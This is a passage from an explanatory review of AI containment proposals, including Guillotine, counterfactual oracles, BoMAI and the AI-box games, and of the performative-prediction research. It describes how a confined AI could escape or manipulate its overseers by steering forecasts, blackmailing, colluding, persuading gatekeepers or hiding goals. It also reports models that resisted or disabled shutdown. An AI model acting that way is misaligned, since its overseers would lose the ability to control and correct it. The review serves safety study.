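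An air gap leaves much of the problem unsolved, because test results are worthless if the AI can alter them. Developers must be able to trust that logs and debugging tools show the calculation that actually took place. They must also be able to repeat a run exactly, so any randomness has to come from a recorded starting number. Experiments that share hardware must not be able to signal to one another. The container also needs tripwires, which shut the system down when something looks wrong, and the AI must not be able to remove them or study them in detail. People can undermine these safeguards by plugging in a forbidden cable to get around a technical problem, or by switching off a tripwire that raises too many false alarms.

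Babcock and colleagues sort containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines, takes about as much effort as using a software library. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware, noticeably slows the work but remains practical. Heavy containment severely limits what developers can do with the AI. *Guidelines* predicts that in a competitive race heavy containment would make a careful team fall behind, so responsible teams are more likely to accept medium containment. Vinge made a similar point about strict rules, but Babcock and colleagues took it as a reason to improve the kinds of containment that teams can practically use.

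The researchers searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years. They therefore proposed nesting different kinds of barrier, with alarms in the outer layers, so that one flaw would not open the whole container. Layers help most when their weaknesses are unrelated, because a single bug in a shared component, such as a graphics driver, could defeat every barrier that relies on it.

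*Guidelines* also distinguishes tripwires that monitor a program's actions from those that monitor its thinking. Even without knowing how an AI works, engineers can begin work on detecting whether it has changed its own code. But they would need to understand its internal workings to detect that it is planning to deceive its developers, and in 2017 the researchers did not think anyone could yet design such a check.

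### Guillotine

The most detailed hardware proposal of this group is *Guillotine* (2025), by Mickens, Radway and Netravali, three computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton. It deals with hypervisors, the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. On an ordinary computer, the hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it supervises, and both leave traces in shared parts of the chip, such as its fast cache memory. A program can sometimes work out what the hypervisor is doing from how quickly its own instructions run. A malicious model could use that knowledge to plan an escape.

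Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores, each with its own memory. The model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, but a hypervisor core can stop a model core, read or change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power. It can also wipe traces from the chip, in case the model has stored information there for later use, and stop the model from creating new program code while it runs, which is meant to prevent the model from rewriting itself to become more intelligent.

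A model in Guillotine cannot contact a network, a disk or even a graphics processor directly. It writes each request into a small region of memory shared with a hypervisor core and alerts the core, which examines the request and carries it out if it seems reasonable. This lets the hypervisor record every input and output, along with the steps between them. Lampson had to trust a supervisor that shared its machine with the confined program. Guillotine removes most of that sharing but not all of it, since a model could still time its requests.

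The physical layer has six settings, which Mickens and colleagues call isolation levels. At the ordinary level, the model may receive any input and send any output through the monitored channels. On "probation", the operators restrict those channels or keep fuller records. When "severed", the model has no channels, but its cores stay on so that investigators can examine it. When it is "offline", the power is off and machinery has disconnected the cables. "Decapitation" damages the cables, which someone must replace by hand before the model can run again. "Immolation" destroys the whole installation by fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse.

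Seven administrators control these levels from a separate console. Any three can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to relax it. If a model won over four of them, they could not release it, and the other three could still shut it down. If it won over five, they could release it, and the other two could not shut it down. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation without a vote but can never relax it. It also exchanges regular signals with the console, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

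Mickens and colleagues also plan for a model that persuades a technician to tamper with the equipment. The chips would show signs of tampering, and inspectors would check for added or altered hardware. Each Guillotine system would identify itself when it connected to another computer, and would refuse connections from other Guillotine systems so that dangerous models could not improve one another. Two models might still exchange messages through an ordinary server that both can reach.

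The biggest difference between Guillotine and the locked room is that Guillotine does not ordinarily keep the model offline or limit it to short answers. Safety depends on noticing misbehaviour in time, but Mickens and colleagues treat the misbehaviour detector as a black box and only sketch what it might do, such as filtering suspicious requests or interrupting a harmful calculation. The hypervisor can read every number in a model's memory, but *Guillotine* opens by explaining that people do not understand what those numbers mean. *Guidelines* found the same obstacle with tripwires for deceptive plans.

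Mickens and colleagues report no prototype of Guillotine. It would need new processors, and they want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor software is correct, which they admit takes a great deal of labour. The design could also slow a model down considerably, because every request to a graphics processor has to pass through a hypervisor core, but nobody can measure by how much without a prototype. The researchers expect owners to need legal encouragement to use such systems, so they propose that regulators require them for the riskiest models, inspect the sites in person and reduce the legal liability of companies that comply.

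| Proposal | What is blocked | What may pass | Who decides | Built or only described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lampson, 1973 | Leaks to anyone except the customer | Any answer to the customer | The customer, with a trusted supervisor enforcing the limits | Described as rules |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Knowledge of the outside world, and ideally all output | Whatever people observe of the simulation | The people running the simulation | Described |
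| Christiano, 2010 | Any readable result without the key | The part of the answer that someone decrypts | The key holder | Described |
| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012 | Physical action and, after a reset, memory | Answers, as short as "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | The gatekeeper | Described |
| Yampolskiy, 2012 | Communication above a chosen level | At the strict end, a few shuffled yes-or-no answers | The operators | Described |
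| Babcock and colleagues, 2016–2017 | Unintended channels and tampering with tests | Test results and the outputs that developers permit | The developers, with automatic tripwires | Described, partly using existing tools |
| Mickens and colleagues, 2025 | Direct access to devices, the hypervisor and new program code | At the ordinary level, any monitored input or output | A detector and seven administrators | Described, with no prototype reported |

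## If the box is perfect, can the answers still do harm?

The containment designs from Lampson to Guillotine are meant to ensure that nothing leaves the machine except what its operators permit. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that this has worked, and point out that even a perfectly boxed AI affects the world through its answers. People question an oracle because they mean to act on its answers, so an oracle whose answers changed nothing would be useless.

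Some of the dangers they list, such as bribery, blackmail and feigned goodwill, need enough text for a conversation. But an answer as short as a number can also do harm if people act on it.

### What thirty bits can do

A nine-digit number, like the ones the Machine gives in *Person of Interest*, has a billion possible values, so it carries about 30 bits. One number a day adds up to about 11,000 bits in a year. That is 1.4 kilobytes, the length of a short e-mail, and far too little to get a copy of the model out of the box.

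About 28 bits are enough to single out any one of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. An answer that short can do harm by identifying a person to readers who have the officers, money and weapons to act on it.

Checking that every answer is true still leaves the system with much of this power. Suppose a hundred people are in danger on a given day and the system may name one of them. Any of the hundred names would be a true answer, so the system could let a particular person die by naming someone else, and an auditor would find no errors. The operators could require it to name whoever is in the most danger, but to enforce this they would have to check its estimates for the people it didn't name.

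### When a forecast makes itself true

The forecast from the locked room could make a bank fail if depositors acted on it. In a similar example from *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026), the US Federal Reserve predicts a recession and businesses respond by building fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely. Knowing about this effect doesn't prevent it, because an owner who thinks the forecast is baseless still has reason to hold back on building if other owners are likely to believe it. Depositors reason the same way during a bank run.

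Suppose a bank has an 8 per cent chance of a run if nobody reads a forecast. If the newspapers publish a figure of 10 per cent, a few nervous customers withdraw their savings and the chance rises to 10 per cent. If they publish 97 per cent, customers rush to withdraw and the chance rises to 97 per cent. Either forecast is accurate once people have read it. Researchers call such a forecast a fixed point.

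A common way to score forecasts is by squared error, where lower is better. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.81 if the run happens (0.9 squared) and 0.01 if it doesn't. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.09. For a forecast of 97 per cent, it is about 0.03. A system that can choose between the two therefore scores better by forecasting 97 per cent, which makes the run twelve times as likely as if it had stayed silent. That choice takes a single bit, and anyone who later compared the system's forecasts with events would find them very accurate.

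The best score may not even come from an accurate forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank run in which a newspaper's AI publishes a probability *p* and the true probability becomes *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). The fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Putting some values into the formula gives these results:

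| Published forecast | Chance of a run once people have read it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by saying the run is certain, even though that overstates the danger. Scoring rewards a forecaster both for being right and for making the outcome easier to predict, and here the second effect outweighs the first.

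Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, as long as the forecast cannot influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the forecast can influence the outcome, every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards an inaccurate forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point (a forecast that is still accurate after its own influence is counted) unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 100 per cent. In their simulations of 948 randomly generated situations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10.

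For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as the designers like, provided there is a known limit on how strongly readers react. These rules create very uneven incentives, and designers might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Even under the special rules, the system prefers some fixed points to others, so it could still favour the forecast that ruins the bank.

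Other forecasts become less likely to come true because someone made them. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls these self-refuting prophecies. Warnings are often meant to work this way. Imagine that the police protect anyone whose forecast risk of being murdered is above 50 per cent. One man's risk is 80 per cent without protection and 2 per cent with it. No published forecast of his risk can be right, because a forecast above 50 per cent lowers the risk to 2 per cent and any other forecast leaves it at 80. A fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after people react to it, always exists if their reactions change smoothly with the forecast, but a sharp threshold like this one can remove it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) includes self-defeating cases in which squared error fails to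 reward correct forecasts.

### Steering without a plan

A system can cause the bank to fail without having that as a goal. In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a forecasting system built only to be accurate ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* highlights two of the story's worries. One is that the system's answers move share prices and votes, and the other is that it nudges people towards lives that are easier to predict.

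That nudge can come from a simple feedback loop. Suppose someone asks the system each morning when they will leave for work, and follows the answer because it is convenient. The system learns from the result and becomes more confident in its predictions. The person's habits also become more regular, though this was neither the person's goal nor the system's.

In the bank-run formula, the outcome can depend heavily on the first forecast. Suppose a simple program publishes a forecast, measures how often runs follow, and publishes that rate as its next forecast. If it starts at 55 per cent, its forecasts drift down to 10 per cent and the bank is fairly safe, but if it starts at 65 per cent, they drift up to 90 per cent and the bank will probably fail.

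Perdomo and colleagues named this subject "performative prediction" in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it describes an utterance that does something by being spoken, such as a promise. Perdomo and colleagues distinguished two standards for a predictor. A performatively optimal predictor has the best score when its effect on the world is counted. A performatively stable predictor has the best score given the reaction it has already caused, so it gets no credit for changing that reaction.

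The drifting program ends at a stable forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such training methods could be safer, because the system reports honestly and does not choose a stable forecast to serve a goal. That would do little to help customers of a bank whose forecast has drifted to 90 per cent, but nothing is pushing every bank in the same direction.

Retraining on new data is a standard response to performative effects, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), but the new data can be misleading. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose developers use data from existing users to learn about future users, when both groups react to the app's predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicted and future users do the opposite, so the app tests well and then fails. Rodemann and colleagues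 prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

The danger is greater if designers reward accuracy over a long period. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that such a system might do well by making the world more predictable. It could give up some accuracy today to make the world easier to predict next year, which a system scored on one answer at a time has no reason to do.

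### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Switching an oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its reason to manipulate the reader. It would also remove its reason to answer well, because it could never earn anything for being right. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle restores that incentive by occasionally hiding an answer and scoring it. It works as follows:

1. The users ask about something a machine can measure later, such as whether a bank will suffer a run this month.
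2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides where the answer goes. There might be a 1 per cent chance of an "erasure", in which an automatic scorer receives the answer and no person ever sees it.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the users read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, the scorer waits to see what happens at the bank, compares this with the answer and gives the oracle its reward.

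The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a proper scoring rule. *I* is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 if it isn't, so the reward is zero for every answer that people read.

In the bank example, the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads the forecast, and the chance of a run is then 8 per cent. Answering 8 per cent gives an expected squared error of about 0.07. Answering 97 per cent gives about 0.87, because no depositor would see the forecast and panic. If people did read the false forecast, it could start a run, but the oracle would already be switched off and its reward would be zero. The same reasoning applies to a message that would persuade someone to release the oracle. All this assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the scorer.

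Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the reward rule on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see them, each company's actual profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 once the network had published a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw the prediction.

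For some purposes, it is right to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Someone who wants to prevent a murder needs to know who is in danger if nobody intervenes. But the counterfactual oracle will not tell an investor what next month's share price will be after everyone has read the forecast. Withholding a forecast can also have effects of its own. If a bank regulator expects one every morning and one day receives a blank page, the blank might cause alarm, and the oracle's answer would have to allow for that.

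The design also slows learning. If the system hides 1 per cent of answers, 100 questions produce one scored answer on average, and more than a third of such batches produce none. Five hundred scored answers would take about 50,000 questions. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but leaves users without a forecast more often. They can reduce this problem by asking many questions together, so that one erasure produces many scores.

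Those scores are useful only if the scorer can find out the truth. To learn whether a medical treatment works, someone has to give it to patients even when an erasure has hidden the oracle's answer about it. The oracle therefore can't be used for many of the decisions people most want advice on, such as whether to try something irreversible.

### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the answers to a fixed list. The designers either check each entry or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. A list of ten companies is easy to check, but a nine-digit output has a billion possible values. If the output identifies a person, whether it is safe depends on what the readers will do to that person.

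The reward covers one episode, which runs from the question until the users have scored the answer. If they ask which of ten companies' shares will do best this week, the oracle gets a reward of 1 if its choice comes first, 0 if it comes last, and evenly spaced amounts for the ranks in between. The oracle must gain nothing from later episodes, or it could spread a dangerous message over several answers.

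The design can handle questions that have no answer key. To find the most promising research project on a list, the users can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. They can judge this subjectively, so they don't have to define success in advance. A counterfactual oracle could not work this way because its scorer has to be automatic.

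Since people do read these answers, the low-bandwidth oracle can make its own predictions come true. For example, a large company might have a 40 per cent chance of being the week's best performer and a small one a 5 per cent chance. Few people trade the small company's shares, so the oracle's endorsement would push up their price sharply and raise the company's chance to 90 per cent. The same endorsement would raise the large company's chance only to 50 per cent. The oracle is therefore more likely to be right if it names the small company. Even if the prediction comes true, the buyers may be left with overpriced shares.

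Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. For example, users could ask which of several existing proofs contains a mistake, since reading the answer doesn't change the proofs. For financial and political questions, users may not know in advance how strongly people will react to the answer.

The two designs also guard against only one kind of disaster. Armstrong and O'Rourke model the danger as the oracle's escape, so their list counts as safe if no entry leads to the oracle's release. An answer that bankrupts a company would still count as safe if the oracle stayed in its box.

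### A reward that ends at the door

A researcher who wants a cancer treatment or a new theory needs more than an entry from a list. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), an agent that can write freely. It shares a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed.

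The operator has to press a button to open the door, and the button ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI receives zero reward for any remaining steps. It chooses its actions to maximise reward within the current episode only, so it has nothing to gain from a plan that the operator would carry out in the outside world, such as taking over a power station.

This argument has a gap. The rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and an advanced agent might suspect that the stored number is what counts. It could then trick the operator into starting something that would later alter the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent cannot tell from experience whether altering it would work.

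Cohen and colleagues respond by having BoMAI start with less confidence in models of the world that need more memory during an episode. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks events outside. If this penalty is severe enough, BoMAI should come to rely on models in which influencing the outside world brings no reward.

They prove that the probability of this happening and lasting approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more extreme. The proof depends on the assumption that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous model needs more memory than the true model. As indirect support, they found that memory use increased with environment size among above-median programs on a public leaderboard. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over during some early episodes.

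Both results describe long-run behavior. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to plan anything elaborate there. Nobody could run BoMAI as they define it, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, but they hope designers of practical systems can borrow the room and the short episodes.

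An unambitious AI can also give bad advice. BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, so it has an incentive to offer a false solution if the operator won't notice the flaw. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a fault that people can correct by trial and error. They suggest asking in a later episode for the best argument against a proposal, so that the operators become better judges. This works if the operators find the flaw before they act on the advice, but if the advice is a plan to rescue a bank, they might not find it until the bank fails.

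Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This defence works only if the operator recognises which actions would carry out the threat and nobody else follows BoMAI's instructions.

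The early reward also makes BoMAI a poor forecaster. The operator has to score its answer before leaving the room, and so can judge a prediction about next month only by how plausible it sounds. The counterfactual oracle's scorer can wait to see what happens, because nobody reads the answer in the meantime.

### More than one oracle

These arguments are simplest when there is only one oracle. After an erasure, the users of a counterfactual oracle might be tempted to put the same question to a second one, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. If the first oracle's prediction accounts for this, it will no longer describe a world without a forecast. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, people would read the second oracle's answer 99 times out of 100, so the first oracle would usually be predicting how they react to that answer.

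A single owner can forbid second questions, but rival banks or governments would each have their own oracle. A bank's oracle could honestly forecast a world in which nobody reads its answer but investors read the other oracles' answers. The forecasts could then influence one another even if every owner followed the instructions.

Using several predictors can also help keep their predictions honest. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) starts with a single predictor that tells a decision-maker what would happen under each available choice. Each prediction assumes a particular choice, so the decision-maker cannot change its accuracy by reacting to it. But the predictor can influence which choice the decision-maker makes.

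Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), which can be restated with a regulator choosing between two plans to save a bank, the first with a 50 per cent chance of success and the second with 25 per cent. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens, so the score is always negative and closer to zero is better. If the predictor is honest, the regulator picks the first plan and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the first plan a 20 per cent chance, the regulator picks the second, and an honest forecast for that plan has an expected score of −0.56. The predictor can expect a better score from the worse plan because that plan's likely failure is easier to predict than the first plan's even odds.

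Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average of the others' scores. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the regulator towards a predictable plan, because doing so raises every predictor's score equally. It can increase its reward only by being more accurate than the others. Hudson proves that under suitable decision rules the regulator ends up with the better plan, and that only this kind of zero-sum competition guarantees it.

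The main proof assumes all the predictors have the true probabilities. Real predictors would have different information and might make the same mistakes. The predictors also compete on predictions about a known set of choices, so the competition doesn't stop two oracles from colluding on a dangerous message.

### When training produces a different aim

A reward rule specifies what a system is rewarded for, but it does not guarantee that training will produce a system that pursues only that reward. BoMAI avoids this problem in theory because its algorithm calculates the best action directly, which is also why nobody can run it. A practical oracle would be a trained network, and it might have learned a broader aim, such as being right as often as possible. If it also pursued that aim in the answers people read, it would have a reason to announce the bank run even though the formula does not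 reward it for doing so.

Hudson describes several ways a predictor could become manipulative even if nobody deliberately rewards it for affecting the world. It might compare the expected scores of possible predictions, including the effect of announcing each one. It might learn from historical records, which its answers could not change, and then behave differently once it detects that people are listening. Competition could also select for manipulation. If customers keep buying from the company with the best record, a forecaster that makes events more predictable will drive out an honest rival.

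Hudson's experiments in a simple simulated environment suggest that once a model has learned to manipulate, removing the incentive may not be enough to stop it. Zero-sum training reduced the manipulation faster and further than just removing the reward for it. An existing AI model turned into a counterfactual oracle might therefore start with manipulative habits that the new reward rule is slow to remove.

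The most recent proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), tries to prevent such aims from forming. It describes a predictor that learns from a fixed collection of data and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. Developers also may not choose between versions based on how well they perform after release. The data present most text as a record of who claimed what. For example, "The chairman said that deposits are safe" is recorded as a fact about the chairman, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the deposits are safe. This is meant to stop it from imitating the people it reads about, including their goals.

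Separate software decides which answers to release. It can use the predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause a specified harm, and withhold the answer if the risk is too high. When several forecasts would each come true if published, the software chooses among them by written rules that people can audit. In the bank example, a rule would probably select the 10 per cent forecast over the 97 per cent one. The predictor no longer makes the choice, but somebody has to write rules that work well in cases they have not foreseen.

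One suggested rule is that if no forecast would be accurate once published, the software should publish the one that comes closest. For the man who gets police protection only if his forecast risk is above 50 per cent, the closest figure is exactly 50. It is 30 points too low, while any higher figure would be at least 48 points too high. The rule would leave him unprotected, so a separate safety rule would have to override it.

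Bengio and colleagues also derive a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by how well they fit the training data, find the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and multiply that share by the most that training could increase it. If the share were one in a billion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both factors should be small, because a harmful plan needs many coordinated false answers and nothing in the training rewards them. They have not measured either factor in a real system.

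They acknowledge that a predictor could still develop an inner goal that its stated reasoning doesn't reveal, though they expect such a goal to be hard to hide over many answers. They leave open whether the guarantee holds when several such predictors interact. The guarantee also applies only to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it might not cover a forecast that starts a bank run.

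## Could the AI talk someone into letting it out?

A system that can write whole sentences can ask its gatekeeper to release it and give reasons. Vinge expected that a confined AI that thought fast enough would come up with advice that led to its release, but people who favoured boxing often replied that they could simply refuse to let it out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing a game against people who said this.

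### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky played the AI and his opponent played the gatekeeper. They typed to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper had not let him out by then, Yudkowsky paid them $10. The gatekeeper could resolve to refuse in advance, as firmly as they liked. In the e-mail *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that the people he was arguing with planned to keep an AI boxed until it convinced them it was friendly, and that they could not imagine anything it might say that would convince them against their will.

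Most of the rules favour the gatekeeper. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player's account, the gatekeeper has to keep talking but can be irrational, drop out of character or refuse every request. The AI player may lie, and may make threats within the story, but cannot offer real bribes. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to it. One rule greatly helps the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is" and both must treat the cure as real, whereas an actual AI would have to find one.

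Yudkowsky won the first game, against Nathan Russell in March 2002, and a second, for $20, by July. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more, for which people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. The first two gatekeepers had only passed up a small prize by giving in. He won the first of the later games and lost the next two, which left him with three wins in five. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He has said only that his method involved no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

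The gatekeeper who let Yudkowsky out in the high-stakes game later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win, and he still supported boxing. Five games are too few to show whether the stakes mattered. If they made no difference, three wins placed at random among five games would include both low-stakes games 30 per cent of the time.

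LessWrong's entry reports that Justin Corwin also played the AI, in 26 games, and won many of them. He approached his opponents, whereas Yudkowsky's came to him, and he set no time limit. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, describes one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage found Yudkowsky's rules too lenient towards gatekeepers and wrote a stricter set, which bans them from typing "k" after every message or browsing Facebook during the game. By the end of 2013 Tuxedage had won three games as the AI and lost three. SoundLogic, one of the gatekeepers who gave in, no longer stood by the decision after some thought, and suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "phase" of wanting to let the AI out.

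### Secret transcripts and willing players

Yudkowsky never published his conversations. In another e-mail from July 2002, he explained that readers would look at the transcript and say they wouldn't have fallen for that. If they don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, they will find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. This is reasonable, since a skilled player would try something else on a different opponent.

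Critics answer that secrecy also hides reasons a win might mean very little. The gatekeeper might have taken a real bribe, or given in so that people would take AI safety seriously. A commenter on the account by the later player, a LessWrong user called Datawitch, proposed that a trusted third party read each log and report only whether either had happened. A reader did check the log of Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic and confirmed that it followed the rules, but did not say what had worked. Datawitch objected to publication for a different reason. Datawitch had said things in the game that were too private to post, and thought the conversation would have gone differently if the players had expected an audience.

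The players were also self-selected. Someone who asks to play may be curious about what losing feels like, and gatekeepers who win easily may not bother to write about it, as one winner admitted. Datawitch lost to a housemate, with no money at stake. Some sceptics who read the account offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make them give in.

Using a human to play the AI biases the result in both directions. A person is much less persuasive than a powerful AI could be and has only a few hours, while a real AI might talk to its gatekeepers every day for months. But the gatekeeper may also give in more easily, knowing that the other player is human and that agreeing to the release will harm nobody.

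Yudkowsky calls the games anecdotal evidence. In them, some people who felt certain they would refuse to let the AI out gave in, which is enough to answer the claim that a gatekeeper can always just say no. But the games don't measure how often a trained gatekeeper would fail. Even a low rate would matter for a system in daily use. If the chance of release were 1 per cent each day, independent of other days, the chance of at least one release in a year would be about 97 per cent.

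### Measuring how well AI systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

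| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | Chose the issues and researched them for about 8 hours | 8.3 points |
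| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 6 models | A prompt to persuade by giving information | About 13 points |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI systems still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points in the study where the two competed directly. Across the first two studies, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

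Most of this lead seems to come from how much the AI systems write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

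A gatekeeper could make an AI less persuasive by insisting on short, slow messages, but it would still be about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater. Fifty words also take up more than 300 times as many bits as the single percentage the locked room allows each day.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

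When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### From a donor to a gatekeeper

People can easily agree to give 50 pence to a well-known children's charity because they have no duty to refuse, no reason to distrust the person asking and nothing to fear from saying yes. A gatekeeper, by contrast, knows that the other party is an AI, that it may want to get out and that releasing it could be a disaster. A donor can also give part of the money, whereas a gatekeeper who becomes 13 points more sympathetic to release but still says no has kept the AI contained.

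Warning and training gatekeepers probably helps. In an experiment with 274 people, those who worked through an interactive lesson on how developers train language models were less likely to give in to an AI that asked for money or recommended a hotel. But a gatekeeper would face pressures that a donor does not. The AI could try to persuade the same person every day and learn from each refusal. It could also offer something far more valuable than the good feeling of donating, such as a treatment for the gatekeeper's sick child.

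Checking an AI's work can prompt it to try to persuade the person checking. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to verify GPT-4's answers while solving a business problem. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. A gatekeeper who questions a doubtful claim inside the chat could get the same response.

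### When a machine pleads for itself

No controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had a model argue for its own release or continued operation and measured whether a warned person gave in. Researchers have studied these two parts separately.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a test in which prompts tell a model that someone is about to switch it off. A judge marks whether the model accepts this or resists by pleading, bargaining or asking for a backup. The test measures only what the model writes and has no human listener. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment in which seven models had a task that, if completed, would shut down another AI. The models deceived their users and disabled the shutdown, so they did not need to persuade anyone.

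*It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people respond when a robot shuts down, describes earlier work in which people tended to leave a robot on after it protested emotionally. In another experiment, people with a positive attitude to robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. Those robots had bodies, and leaving one on for a while was a small favour.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested manipulation through text alone. Participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a reply. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that all six kinds of manipulative reply, including pleas not to leave, kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary farewell did. Some participants felt angry, guilty or disturbed. Pleading may gain an AI more time with its gatekeeper but also make the gatekeeper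 dislike it.

Someone can take a chatbot's side even if it uses no persuasive tactics. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), he began to suspect while talking with the model that it was sentient, and then became sure of it. His supervisor rejected the claim and put him on leave, and Lemoine went public. *Artificial Influence* treats this as accidental persuasion by a system that was not trying to convince him.

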